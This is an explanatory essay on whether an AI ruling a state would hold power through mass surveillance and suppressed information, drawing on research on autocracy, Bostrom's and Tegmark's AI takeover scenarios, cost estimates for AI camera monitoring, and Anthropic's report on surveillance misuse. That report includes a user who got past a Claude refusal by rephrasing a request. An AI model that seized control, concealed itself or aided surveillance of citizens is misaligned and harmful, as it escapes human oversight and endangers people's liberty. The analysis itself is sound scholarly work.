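# Whether a ruling AI would keep control through mass surveillance and suppressed information

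## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that an AI could one day govern a state. The claim examined here is that such a ruler would keep control through mass surveillance and information suppression. Mass surveillance means collecting and interpreting data on a whole population, not only on suspects. Information suppression means making information absent, hard to find or risky to look for, whether or not any law forbids it. Both would serve social control, the means by which a ruler gets people to comply and keeps them from acting together against it. No AI has ruled a state, so the claim is a forecast, and anyone arguing for or against it has to draw on the example of human rulers, experiments and theory.

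Suppose a nurse hears from her cousin that hospital staff in another city have walked out. She types the city's name and the word "strike" into the only search engine she can use, and gets no results. She cannot tell whether there is no strike or whether the AI has removed every page about it. The AI has stored her query with her name and the time. She suspects this, so she does not try another wording or mention the strike to colleagues who might have walked out with her. This deters her without anyone arresting her or lying to her.

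### A ruling AI and an AI-assisted autocracy

A ruling AI is an AI system that itself makes and enforces a state's decisions, with no human able to overrule it. An AI-assisted autocracy is rule by a person or party that governs, watches and censors through AI systems. The difference is who makes the final decision, so a party that runs its cameras, censorship and police files entirely on AI still heads an AI-assisted autocracy as long as some official can overrule the AI.

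Some cases are hard to classify. An article on very long-lived totalitarian rule by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who leaves an AI in full control of the army, the surveillance apparatus and cybersecurity, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals after his death. This is an AI-assisted autocracy while he lives, but it becomes a ruling AI once he is dead and nobody can countermand the system, even though all its goals came from a human. In other cases, officials may be able to overrule an AI but hardly ever do so. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that the people operating such systems sometimes comply so weakly with the rules for human oversight that the oversight has no effect. By the definition a human still rules there, but the arrangement is closer to a ruling AI than the formal rules suggest.

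Almost all the available evidence comes from human rule, with or without AI. For example, Sania and her co-authors studied six systems used by human authorities, following each through ten stages from the first idea to its present state: licence-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China and Sfera in Russia. They acknowledge gaps in the study, which relies on public documents about partly covert systems. They conclude that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but can extend their reach and lower their cost, and they trace the harm to choices made by developers, administrators and users.

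That conclusion applies only partly to a ruling AI. A surveillance system should be able to see about as much, at about the same cost, whoever gives the orders. But why it is used and who might refuse to use it depend on the people involved, and a ruling AI might have few people ordering or carrying out surveillance.

### What "sustained by" could mean

The claim that surveillance and suppression would sustain a regime can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about it probably comes from confusing them.

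The claim could mean that mass surveillance and suppressed information are necessary, so a ruler would lose control without them. History counts against this, at least for surveillance. Guriev and Treisman (2019) point out in *Informational Autocrats* that dictators with weak states had little chance of detecting disloyalty and compensated with horrifying punishments. Rafael Trujillo, the Dominican dictator, paraded the corpse of an executed rebel through the man's home province and forced the peasants who had supported him to dance with it. Such rulers kept control with little surveillance. An AI ruler might also find substitutes, such as terror or material abundance, and anyone who defends this reading would have to show why it could not.

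The claim is hard to believe if it literally means that mass surveillance and suppressed information are enough to keep a ruler in power. A record of a nurse's search query deters her only if she expects consequences, so the ruler also needs some ability to punish. People judge a ruler partly by their own living conditions, and censoring search results can't hide shortages from people who see empty shelves.

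The claim could also mean that surveillance and suppression are one contribution among several. This fits how economists model dictatorship. In *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), a dictator can spend on propaganda, on censoring independent media, on co-opting the elite or on equipping police to put down an uprising. The useful questions are then how much surveillance and suppression add, what they cost, and what could replace them. These are also the only questions we can answer with any confidence from the human record.

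Whether an AI would rule in this way is also a separate question from whether it could, because the answer depends on its aims, its alternatives and the resistance it meets, as well as its capability. 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction for a related danger, a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or millennia. It sees a significant chance that powerful AI will give someone the technical capacity to entrench their rule, but it puts the chance that such a regime will actually arise, over roughly the next century, below 1%. That estimate is low in part because it gives a dictator who has the capacity and tries to use it only a 5% chance of success. 80,000 Hours calls the calculation highly simplified, and it mostly concerns human dictators, so the figures should not be applied to a ruling AI. The relevant point is the gap between the two judgments, which may be wider still for a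 ruling AI because predicting what it would do requires an assumption about what it wants. An AI that doesn't care whether nurses strike, for example, has no reason to hide a strike.

### Rule by fear and rule by managed information

The nurse's search combines elements of two quite different models of how autocrats hold on.

The older model is totalitarian rule by fear. In 80,000 Hours' account, its distinguishing feature is that the state forces the whole population into complete subservience through mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an official ideology. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the standard examples. This kind of fear depends on publicity. Franco's regime had a special sentence, *garrote y prensa*, for prisoners whose strangling it wanted newspapers to cover, and Muammar Gaddafi boasted that his opponents had died on television.

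Guriev and Treisman call the newer model informational autocracy. Its rulers stay in power because most citizens believe they are able and well-meaning, which is mistaken but reasonable given what those citizens see. In their account, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite can tell which, but the general public has to infer it from living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to tell it. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. An incompetent ruler therefore has to censor the elite's messages or buy its silence, and both use up money that could have supported living standards. Open violence hurts him because it undermines the image of competence he is paying for. They count Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as the pioneer, and Vladimir Putin's Russia and Hugo Chávez's Venezuela among the later examples (the article dates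 from 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine).

To test the idea, Guriev and Treisman collected data from more than 950 sources on leaders of non-democracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Of the leaders who took power in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year under their rule, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s cohort to 16 percent for the 2000s cohort. Human rights monitoring improved over the period, which should have raised the later counts, so the decline is probably real.

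It is less certain that managed information explains this. The two authors also mention rising education, international pressure and the fading of Cold War ideologies as likely causes. Repression has not gone away, either. Bashar al-Assad's Syria averaged nearly 1,500 political killings a year up to 2015, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt.

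The two models call for opposite kinds of surveillance. A ruler who relies on fear benefits when people know they are being watched. A ruler who relies on a good reputation does better if people do not notice the surveillance, and can use it to identify troublemakers early and deal with them quietly. The same distinction applies to suppression, because an empty results page reveals censorship, whereas a page full of plausible other news does not. The claim is usually stated as if the effects of surveillance and suppression simply add up, but a regime that does both conspicuously may frighten people while also alerting them that there is something to find.

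Some human reasons for restraint would not apply to a ruling AI. Guriev and Treisman studied what happened to long-serving autocrats in the year after they left office. The probability of exile, imprisonment or death was 0.36 for those with no recorded political killings and 0.86 for those with more than 10,000 killings a year. They do not claim that the killings caused these outcomes, but the difference gives a dictator who hopes to retire some reason for restraint. An AI would lack that reason because it has no retirement to protect.

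### Where the idea of an AI ruler comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the most abstract version of the claim. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human. Bostrom adds that such a machine might make itself virtually undetectable in people's day-to-day dealings. A singleton's durability depends partly on surveillance, which, together with mind control and other security technologies, might let it stop internal challenges from emerging.

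A ruling AI need not be a singleton, meaning a single agency that runs everything. If it governs one country among many, its neighbours may invade, its subjects may emigrate, and better-run societies abroad may inspire revolt at home. Bostrom lists these as protections that disappear under a singleton. Suppressing information is also much harder for a ruler with neighbours, because it has to block what foreigners publish as well as what its own people write.

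In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketches twelve ways the world might turn out after advanced AI. In the one he calls "benevolent dictator", a single superintelligence runs the world under strict rules that it has designed to maximise human happiness. Everybody wears a security bracelet, or has an implant, capable of real-time surveillance, punishment, sedation and execution. Crime has almost vanished. Machines produce all necessary goods, and people live in luxurious leisure, in sectors devoted to interests such as learning, religion, parties and wildlife. They know that they live in a dictatorship with extreme surveillance, and most of them think it is a good thing.

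Two details of this scenario count against the claim. Tegmark describes no censorship, and every child gets a basic education that includes knowledge of humanity as a whole and of the right to move to another sector. The life people lead also keeps most of them content, and the AI uses the bracelet against those who break the rules. Tegmark stipulates that most people approve, but a poll inside the story could not easily confirm this, because he also writes that some people wish humans had more say in shaping their society and keep it to themselves, since challenging the machine would be suicidal.

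Other scenarios in the book also involve hidden information. In the "protector god" scenario, a superintelligence steers events while concealing itself, and may even erase people's knowledge that it exists. In another, an AI whose only purpose is to prevent a rival superintelligence monitors researchers, spreads ideas that discourage them and, if necessary, wipes their memories. The bracelet first appears in an AI-assisted autocracy, under a human tyrant who heads a company that controls a superintelligence. The "1984" scenario has no AI ruler. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, describes it as a human-led surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research. The claim therefore combines elements of several of Tegmark's scenarios, and none of those described here contains all of it.

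These thought experiments show what is conceivable. Tegmark says his own stories of AI takeover mainly show that "we're pretty clueless about what will and won't happen". The idea of a ruling AI still circulates, however. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, remarks that the phrase "machines of loving grace", from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, now brings to mind a benevolent AI dictator. It also notes that Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic has suggested, with much hedging, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people.

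### The six premises

The full claim requires six things to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the claim would have about a 26% chance of being true. They are not independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly plausible assumptions can combine into a doubtful conclusion.

1. The ruler can watch everyone. Storing all communications is only half of this. Tegmark distinguishes recording everything for possible later analysis from understanding everything, and the claim needs the understanding, at a bearable cost.
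2. Being watched produces obedience without ruinous errors. People have to change what they do because of the watching, and the system must not punish so many harmless people, or miss so many real opponents, that it defeats its own purpose.
3. Hiding information changes what people believe or whether they act together. If the nurse hears about the strike from her cousin anyway, and her colleagues have heard too, the empty results page has achieved little.
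4. The ruler still learns what it must know. The second search that the nurse did not dare to make would have told the ruler that hospital staff were restless. Frightened people give less away.
5. The ruler needs people's obedience. A human dictator depends on taxpayers, soldiers and police. In Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship machines do the work and the bracelet does the policing. An AI in that position might still watch people and hide things from them, but its power would not depend on either.
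6. The arrangement lasts. Keeping control is a taller order than taking it, and 80,000 Hours name war, resistance and failed succession as what has typically brought totalitarian states down. A ruler that does not die has an obvious answer to the problem of succession. It would still have to survive the wars and the resistance.

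## Whether a state could watch everyone

To watch a whole population, a state has to collect data, link it to individual people, interpret it and act on it. When the nurse types her query about the strike, the search engine collects the words and her login links them to her name. The state then has to work out that a hospital worker who asks about walkouts elsewhere may be thinking of one herself. It could act by having her manager warn her, sending the police to visit her or watching her ward more closely. Each step is worth little without the others. A ruler learns almost nothing from footage of a crowd of strangers until something matches the faces to names, and a file of names is useless if nobody reads it.

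Cameras, phones and cheap storage made collection easy well before anything comparable happened to interpretation, which for a long time only people could do.

### Human labour as the old limit

Mass surveillance used to take many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, about one for every 180 inhabitants. A further one percent of the population served as informants, according to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on Windows on Theory by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. That is about 160,000 informants in a country of some 16 million. The same proportions in the United States today would mean nearly 2 million full-time staff and 3.4 million informants. A state has to pay and supervise them and worry about their loyalty, which the Soviet KGB tried to secure among its officers through repeated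 purges.

Technology first replaced the people who collected information. *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (2014), a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, quotes an estimate that tracking a suspect with a GPS device is 28 times cheaper than assigning officers to follow him. The analysts who made the estimate proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance tenfold. Their legal test treats the expense of following people as itself a protection.

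The journalist James Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes an agency that collected more than it could interpret. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that the NSA's director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyse that much data in real time. After spending billions of dollars, it could show Congress only that the programme had helped to catch a single $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball adds that London has cameras everywhere but no one watches what they record.

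If one guard could follow 20 screens at once, 100 million cameras would need 5 million guards on duty at any moment, and about 21 million in total to cover nights and weekends. At $40,000 each, their wages would come to roughly $840 billion a year.

### What interpreting every camera would cost

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has estimated what it would cost to use AI for the same job. He wrote *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) in March of that year, during a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance. He assumes that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. Providers charge by the token, the small unit in which models process text and images. Patel allows 1,000 tokens per frame at $0.10 per million tokens, which he says is the price of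 a pretty good open-source model that can read images.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 at Patel's price. For 100 million cameras the total is about $31.5 billion a year, which he rounds to $30 billion. That is under half a percent of US federal spending and less than a twentieth of the guards' wages.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

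| Change to one assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| 10 million cameras instead of 100 million | $3.2 billion |
| One frame a minute | $5.3 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| 250 tokens a frame | $7.9 billion |
| 3,000 tokens a frame | $95 billion |
| $3 per million tokens | $946 billion |

The frame rate matters because a person on foot covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, and two people can pass a note between frames. The token price matters because better models generally cost more. Patel's $0.10 per million tokens pays for a small model that can detect three people standing at a bus stop, but working out why they are there may need a larger one. Running a larger model at $3 per million tokens on every camera once a second would cost $9.5 trillion a year, more than the US government's total spending.

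No sensible ruler would buy that, because most frames are dull. Simple software can detect whether anything in a picture has moved. If it discarded nine frames in ten, Patel's bill would fall to about $3.2 billion. The small model could then pass one in a thousand of the remaining frames to the larger model for less than $100 million more. So I think the lower figures in the table are a better guide to what a competent state would pay for this surveillance, provided the cheap first pass picks out the right frames.

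Patel's estimate covers only the cost of having the model read the images. The model also has to write notes, and providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. If the model wrote a 50-token note for each frame, at four times the price per token, the bill would rise by a fifth. Transmitting and storing the images would also cost money. At 100 kilobytes a frame, a year of images would take up over 30 million terabytes, and full video would be many times larger. Many of the cameras presumably belong to shops and households, so a state would have to get access to them, and it would also have to pay for matching faces to names.

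Following up on what the cameras record could be a bigger problem than any of these. The cameras in Patel's example would produce 864 billion frames a day. If the system flagged one frame in a million, it would generate 864,000 cases daily. At five minutes a case, reviewing them would take 9,000 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting any visits to people's homes. An AI could do the reviewing but would need police or machines to make the visits.

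The sum also omits sound and text, but this omission makes surveillance look more expensive than it is. If everyone speaks or writes 20,000 words a day, or roughly 27,000 tokens, a model could read all of it at Patel's price for about $1 per person per year, or some $340 million for the whole United States. Microphones and transcription would add to the cost. But words are far cheaper to process than pictures, and they reveal much more about what people think. A ruler worried about strikes would probably learn more from messages and search queries than from 100 million cameras.

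### How fast the price is falling

Patel adds that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, his $30 billion would fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. By 2030, he suggests, understanding what happens everywhere in the country might cost the government less than remodelling the White House.

Some of the evidence supports him. The research organisation Epoch AI took leading models' scores on six standard tests and measured how quickly the price per token of matching each score fell. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it was 40-fold a year. But the figures cover only April 2023 to March 2025, and Epoch AI doubts whether the fastest declines, which came towards the end of that period, will persist.

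Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found slower declines than Epoch AI did. They calculated the cost of completing a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens at the time. Newer models often "reason" at length before answering, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, the decline was smaller by nearly half. They attribute the difference from Epoch AI's results to this method, the later period and their larger sample of models.

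Patel's tenfold figure is therefore at the top of their main range, and it seems even less likely to hold for a simple task. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on a difficult science test, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Describing a street scene is presumably closer to the easy end, since Patel assumes that a model costing $0.10 per million tokens can do it. Epoch AI's table lists small models at $0.07 to $0.13 as early as 2024. The comparison is loose because Patel counts only the tokens a model reads, but prices at the bottom of the market do not seem to have fallen tenfold between then and March 2026. The models available for about ten cents have probably improved instead.

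The preprint *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also reports falling prices, with the price of economy models halving every 1.10 years (a 1.9-fold fall each year) and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. The table below applies these rates to Patel's $31.5 billion.

| Assumed fall in price each year | Cost of Patel's scheme in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10-fold (Patel) | $3 million |
| 5-fold (low end of the main range in Gundlach and colleagues) | $50 million |
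| 1.9-fold (economy models in Du) | $2.5 billion |
| 1.7-fold (lowest-scoring models in Gundlach and colleagues) | $3.8 billion |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, and none of the underlying data comes from tests of video analysis. But a rich state could pay any of these sums, so it could afford the surveillance whether or not Patel's trend holds. A ruler who wanted the best available model for everything could face rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable at any given time, was rising 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were getting bigger and reasoning for longer.

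A ruling AI would run its own data centres, so it would not have to pay list prices, which include a seller's profit margin. Its costs would be chips, electricity and the other uses it could have made of them. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, and the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The AI's costs would keep falling only if somebody, possibly the AI itself, kept improving the technology.

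### A monitor on every person

Bostrom, the philosopher behind the idea of a singleton, has described a scheme that would follow people rather than watch places as Patel's cameras do. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag resembles the security bracelet in Tegmark's story, but it cannot injure the wearer. It would continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI would classify what the wearer was doing. If something looked suspicious, the system would send the feed to a monitoring station, where a human officer would review it and decide whether to speak to the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

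Bostrom designed this while exploring what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, roughly the idea that technology may at some point make mass destruction so easy that civilisation as now organised would not survive it. In one of his examples, anybody could build a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. If even one person in a million were willing to destroy a city whatever the penalty, deterrence would fail, and the state would have to catch people while they were still preparing. His purpose was not to keep a government in power, though he acknowledges that the same capability could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion.

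Bostrom writes that if the cost of continuous monitoring fell to US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, this comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He offers the $140 figure as a condition, not an estimate, and does not break it down by device, network or staff.

At Patel's prices, interpreting one video feed for each person, sampled every ten seconds, would cost $315 a year, more than twice Bostrom's figure of $140. Using several cameras per tag and a higher frame rate would cost more, as would the tags, the network and the monitoring stations. But the price of interpretation would only have to fall by a factor of 2.25 to reach $140, which would take about a year and a half even at the slowest rate in the table above. By this rough estimate, tagging everyone on Earth was still too expensive in 2026, but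 not by a wide margin, and a single rich country could already afford a crude version.

A surveillance system built to stop bomb-makers might be a poor way to find strike organisers, even though it records both, because the two purposes require different kinds of interpretation. Assembling a bomb involves handling particular materials that a camera might recognise, while organising a strike mostly involves talking to colleagues, which people do all day for other reasons.

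### What states already do

China is the most developed example of a state that combines data collection with linking. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Xiao, 2019) describes large video-surveillance projects with face recognition, software that identifies speakers on phone calls and a sweeping programme of DNA collection. These systems link data to people's bodies. Regulations introduced in December 2012 had already begun linking it to their names, by requiring people to give their real names to go online by mobile phone or to register social media accounts. Xiao's article describes the situation in early 2019, so it probably understates what the systems can do now.

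Governments are also trying to combine the data they already hold. The rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hong Kong's Chief Executive announced plans for an "AI City Brain", which would analyse data from government departments and the city's digital infrastructure in real time. Its stated purpose is to improve urban management and emergency response, and a senior official later said it was not intended to watch individuals. HRIC points out that it would include a police-led platform. The project is still a plan, so it is evidence only of what the government wants to build.

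In the United States, companies collect much of the data and government agencies buy it. Patel notes that the government can buy, in bulk and without a warrant, data that people have given to their banks, phone carriers and email providers. Since 2018 the Supreme Court has generally required a warrant when police demand long-term location records from a phone company, so Patel goes a little too far when he says that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, does not protect such data at all. Purchased data also makes it easier to link accounts to people. As Ball explains, a person who once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service has connected that account to a real name and perhaps a home address. His article opens with an imagined crackdown on protesters, but he argues that all the technology in it already exists and is widely used.

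Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides better evidence on interpretation. It describes surveillance operations that the company found among users of its Claude models and shut down between January and July 2026. One operator, probably working for China's religious affairs apparatus, produced dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in templates that included a heading for leverage officials could use against the person. Anthropic says that a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month, but it does not explain how it arrived at that number.

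In Iran, two units with links to the security services logged what they gathered in a shared case-management system called Arman. Each person's file listed their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". In China, a user linked to a municipal cyber police unit asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", including close monitoring and coercive interviews.

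Most of these operations were targeted rather than mass surveillance. The Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, out of a population of around 90 million. Another analysis covered more than 155,000 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition accounts. These operators used AI to do the traditional work of a political police force with fewer staff. They targeted the kinds of people such forces have always watched, and nothing in these cases suggests that anyone was interpreting the lives of ordinary Iranians.

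Mali comes closer to watching everyone. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, built a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise speakers after they change SIM cards, and matches people against the national biometric registry. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on it. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed. Mali is one of the poorest countries in the world, so its system suggests that a lack of money or engineers no longer does much to stop a state from collecting and linking this data. The system still seems to interpret the data only when an officer asks about a number.

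Anthropic chose these cases as notable rather than typical, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. The company can see how people use its own product, but it usually cannot tell whether a dossier led to an arrest. Another company's disclosure offers some support. HRIC notes that OpenAI had earlier reported a similar case, in which a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

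The cases apply quite well to a ruling AI in terms of labour, because the AI would be doing work that Claude has already done for human officials. Anthropic could close its users' accounts, and Claude refused some of their requests. A ruling AI would not face this obstacle, but it was a weak one even for human rulers. The Malian platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant, because it runs on local models inside the country.

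### What would stay out of reach

End-to-end encryption limits what a state can collect, because the network operator cannot read the messages. The operator can still record who contacted whom and when, and the Malian platform flags people who use encryption or virtual private networks, so hiding the content may draw attention to the person. A ruler can also get messages without breaking the encryption. One China-based operation in Anthropic's report analysed chatter from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and an Iranian developer built malware that recorded keystrokes while the Telegram app was open. These methods take more work than tapping a cable because they must target each group or device individually. A ruling AI might have enough labour for that. It could also ban encrypted apps or control the software on every phone, though this would do some harm to the banks and businesses that rely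 on encryption.

Talk that never touches a device is harder to collect. Cameras cover only the places they point at, and most don't record sound, so Patel's $31.5 billion system would fall short of the understanding of "every single nook and cranny" of the country that he describes. It would miss a conversation between two nurses who leave their phones in a locker and talk in a stairwell. To hear them, the ruler needs a microphone in the stairwell or on the nurses, which is why Bostrom's scheme puts the sensors on people and forbids them to take the tags off. Fields, forests and private homes raise the same problem. The ruler can close these gaps by spending more, but then it also has to detect everyone who covers a lens, swaps a tag or starts whispering.

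Better sensors would not reveal an intention that a person never expresses. A system can guess at one from someone's purchases, friends and movements, but the guess may be wrong. If the nurse drops her search and says nothing to her colleagues, the data looks the same whether she has given up on striking or is waiting for someone else to go first.

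## Whether being watched makes people obey

Surveillance may have led the nurse to drop her search about the strike in either of two ways. She may fear a particular punishment for a particular act, such as dismissal for organising a walkout, which is ordinary deterrence. Or she may give up something lawful, such as reading about another hospital, because she thinks somebody is watching and might hold it against her later. Privacy scholars call this self-censorship a chilling effect. Surveillance can also stop the hospital's staff from organising without changing her mind, if the police use it to find and detain the one colleague who would have called a meeting.

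Surveillance deters people or makes them censor themselves only if they know or suspect that the ruler is watching, whereas removing organisers works better if they don't suspect they are being watched.

### Chance of detection times penalty

The usual model of deterrence comes from the economics of crime. In this model, people go ahead with an act if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the punishment.

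Suppose the nurse is considering handing out leaflets that call for a strike. Dismissal would cost her $40,000, and she values what the leaflets might achieve at $2,000. If the police trace one leafleter in a hundred, her expected loss is $400 and she hands them out. If they trace half, it is $20,000 and she stays at home. She breaks even when the chance of being traced is 5 percent. A ruler who catches only 1 percent of leafleters would need a punishment fifty times as bad, equivalent to losing $2 million, to deter her as much as catching half would. The weak dictatorships that Guriev and Treisman describe were in roughly this position, and they turned to public cruelty. With better detection, a ruler can get the same deterrence from a milder punishment. Surveillance may be even more effective than this example suggests, because criminologists generally find that people respond more to the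 likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

The nurse doesn't know the true chance of detection, so she acts on her own estimate. If she believes it is 50 percent when it is really 1 percent, the ruler deters her as much as a real 50 percent chance would, with far less surveillance. A hidden camera that is certain to identify her won't deter her if she has never heard of it. This gives rulers a reason to publicise some arrests. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, suggests that dictators may publicise a few representative cases while concealing the rest, since admitting to many arrests would reveal how many opponents they have.

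Exaggerated fears may not last, however. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (August 2026), Chen and Zhan combined fieldwork in China with a natural experiment, in which two pilot surveillance projects happened to coincide with two national social surveys. New surveillance raised compliance significantly, but the effect faded, and reinforcing the surveillance could not sustain the initial surge. Chen and Zhan think people get used to the surveillance and revise their estimate of the risk of breaking rules. The nurse might first guess that the risk is 50 percent, then lower her guess after noticing colleagues get away with breaking rules.

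A ruling AI that actually traced half of all leafleters might avoid this decline, because experience would confirm people's fears. To maintain those fears, it would have to keep punishing people, including some it had flagged by mistake.

### Identification after the act

Recordings let a ruler detect an act long after it happened, even if nobody was watching at the time. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* gives two recent Russian examples. Sonya, who is 15, marked a bus stop in the Stavropol region with the surname of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. In June 2026 a court sentenced her to 70 hours of compulsory labour. Yuri, a pensioner in Astrakhan, wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. The authorities identified him from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted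 freedom.

An older example is the "Palace Case", the prosecutions that followed protests in 2021. Police arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a rally, and a court sentenced him to four years in a penal colony. He served a year and a half before being paroled. Global Voices describes the Palace Case as the first in which Russian police arrested people based on video analysis. By 2023 Moscow had more than 220,000 video devices connected to one storage and processing centre.

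Stored footage also makes the chance of detection grow over time. Suppose the police have a 10 percent chance each year of matching a face in an old recording to a name, perhaps because the software improves or the person applies for a new passport. The chance of a match within ten years is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A penalty that may arrive ten years later probably frightens people less than one that arrives tomorrow, but a person who got home safely from a protest still can't conclude that the danger has passed.

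The Russian cases show that police can trace people for very small acts. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because nobody has counted the people who wrote the same words and were never found. Russia's anti-extremism police were also already monitoring the district where the bus stop was, so ordinary police work may have mattered as much as AI in Sonya's case. Surveillance did not deter Sonya or Yuri. If their punishments deterred anyone, it was people who heard about them.

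### What people stopped reading after Snowden

Self-censorship is hard to measure because it consists of things people don't do. Researchers got a chance to measure it in June 2013, when Snowden's disclosures about the NSA suddenly changed what people believed about surveillance while the law on reading and searching stayed the same.

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends, which publishes the relative popularity of searches, to track 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures. Independent raters had scored the terms for sensitivity, and some terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. In a later version of the study, quoted by The Intercept (2016), searches fell by about 5 percent for terms that people believed might get them into trouble with the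 US government. Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches such as "escorts", according to Priceonomics, which suggests that they were worried about the government in particular.

Some press coverage claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called this a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change.

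The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found larger effects on Wikipedia. *Chilling Effects* (Penney 2016) counted monthly views of 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related topics from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views fell from about 2.78 million a month before the June 2013 disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19 percent. Penney then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual change. The sudden drop was over 30 percent, or just under 25 percent when he excluded the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza.

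Total views of English Wikipedia also fell that month, by about 15 percent. After subtracting this, Penney found a fall of about 10 percent, twice what Marthews and Tucker found on Google. He also compared the 30 terrorism articles that raters thought most sensitive with 25 articles about domestic security agencies. Views of the terrorism articles dropped by roughly 26 percent, while views of the security agency articles changed little.

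Views of the terrorism articles went from rising each month to falling, which Penney interprets as a possibly permanent chill. This longer-term result is less secure because the reversal appears only when he leaves out the Hamas article. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 also probably increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. In these studies, a reader who moved to another website, or a searcher who switched from Google to a more private search engine, would also look the same as someone who had given up.

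If surveillance reduced reading by 5 or 10 percent, most of it would continue. But hardly any of these readers had reason to expect a visit from the police, and the effect could be much larger in a country where people do. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (Karpa, 2026) describes an experiment in Kazakhstan in November 2023 that embedded cues about surveillance in a survey of 5,025 people. It reports that perceived surveillance discouraged political expression, and that the effect came from people who consume foreign media, who are the most likely to have information that others lack.

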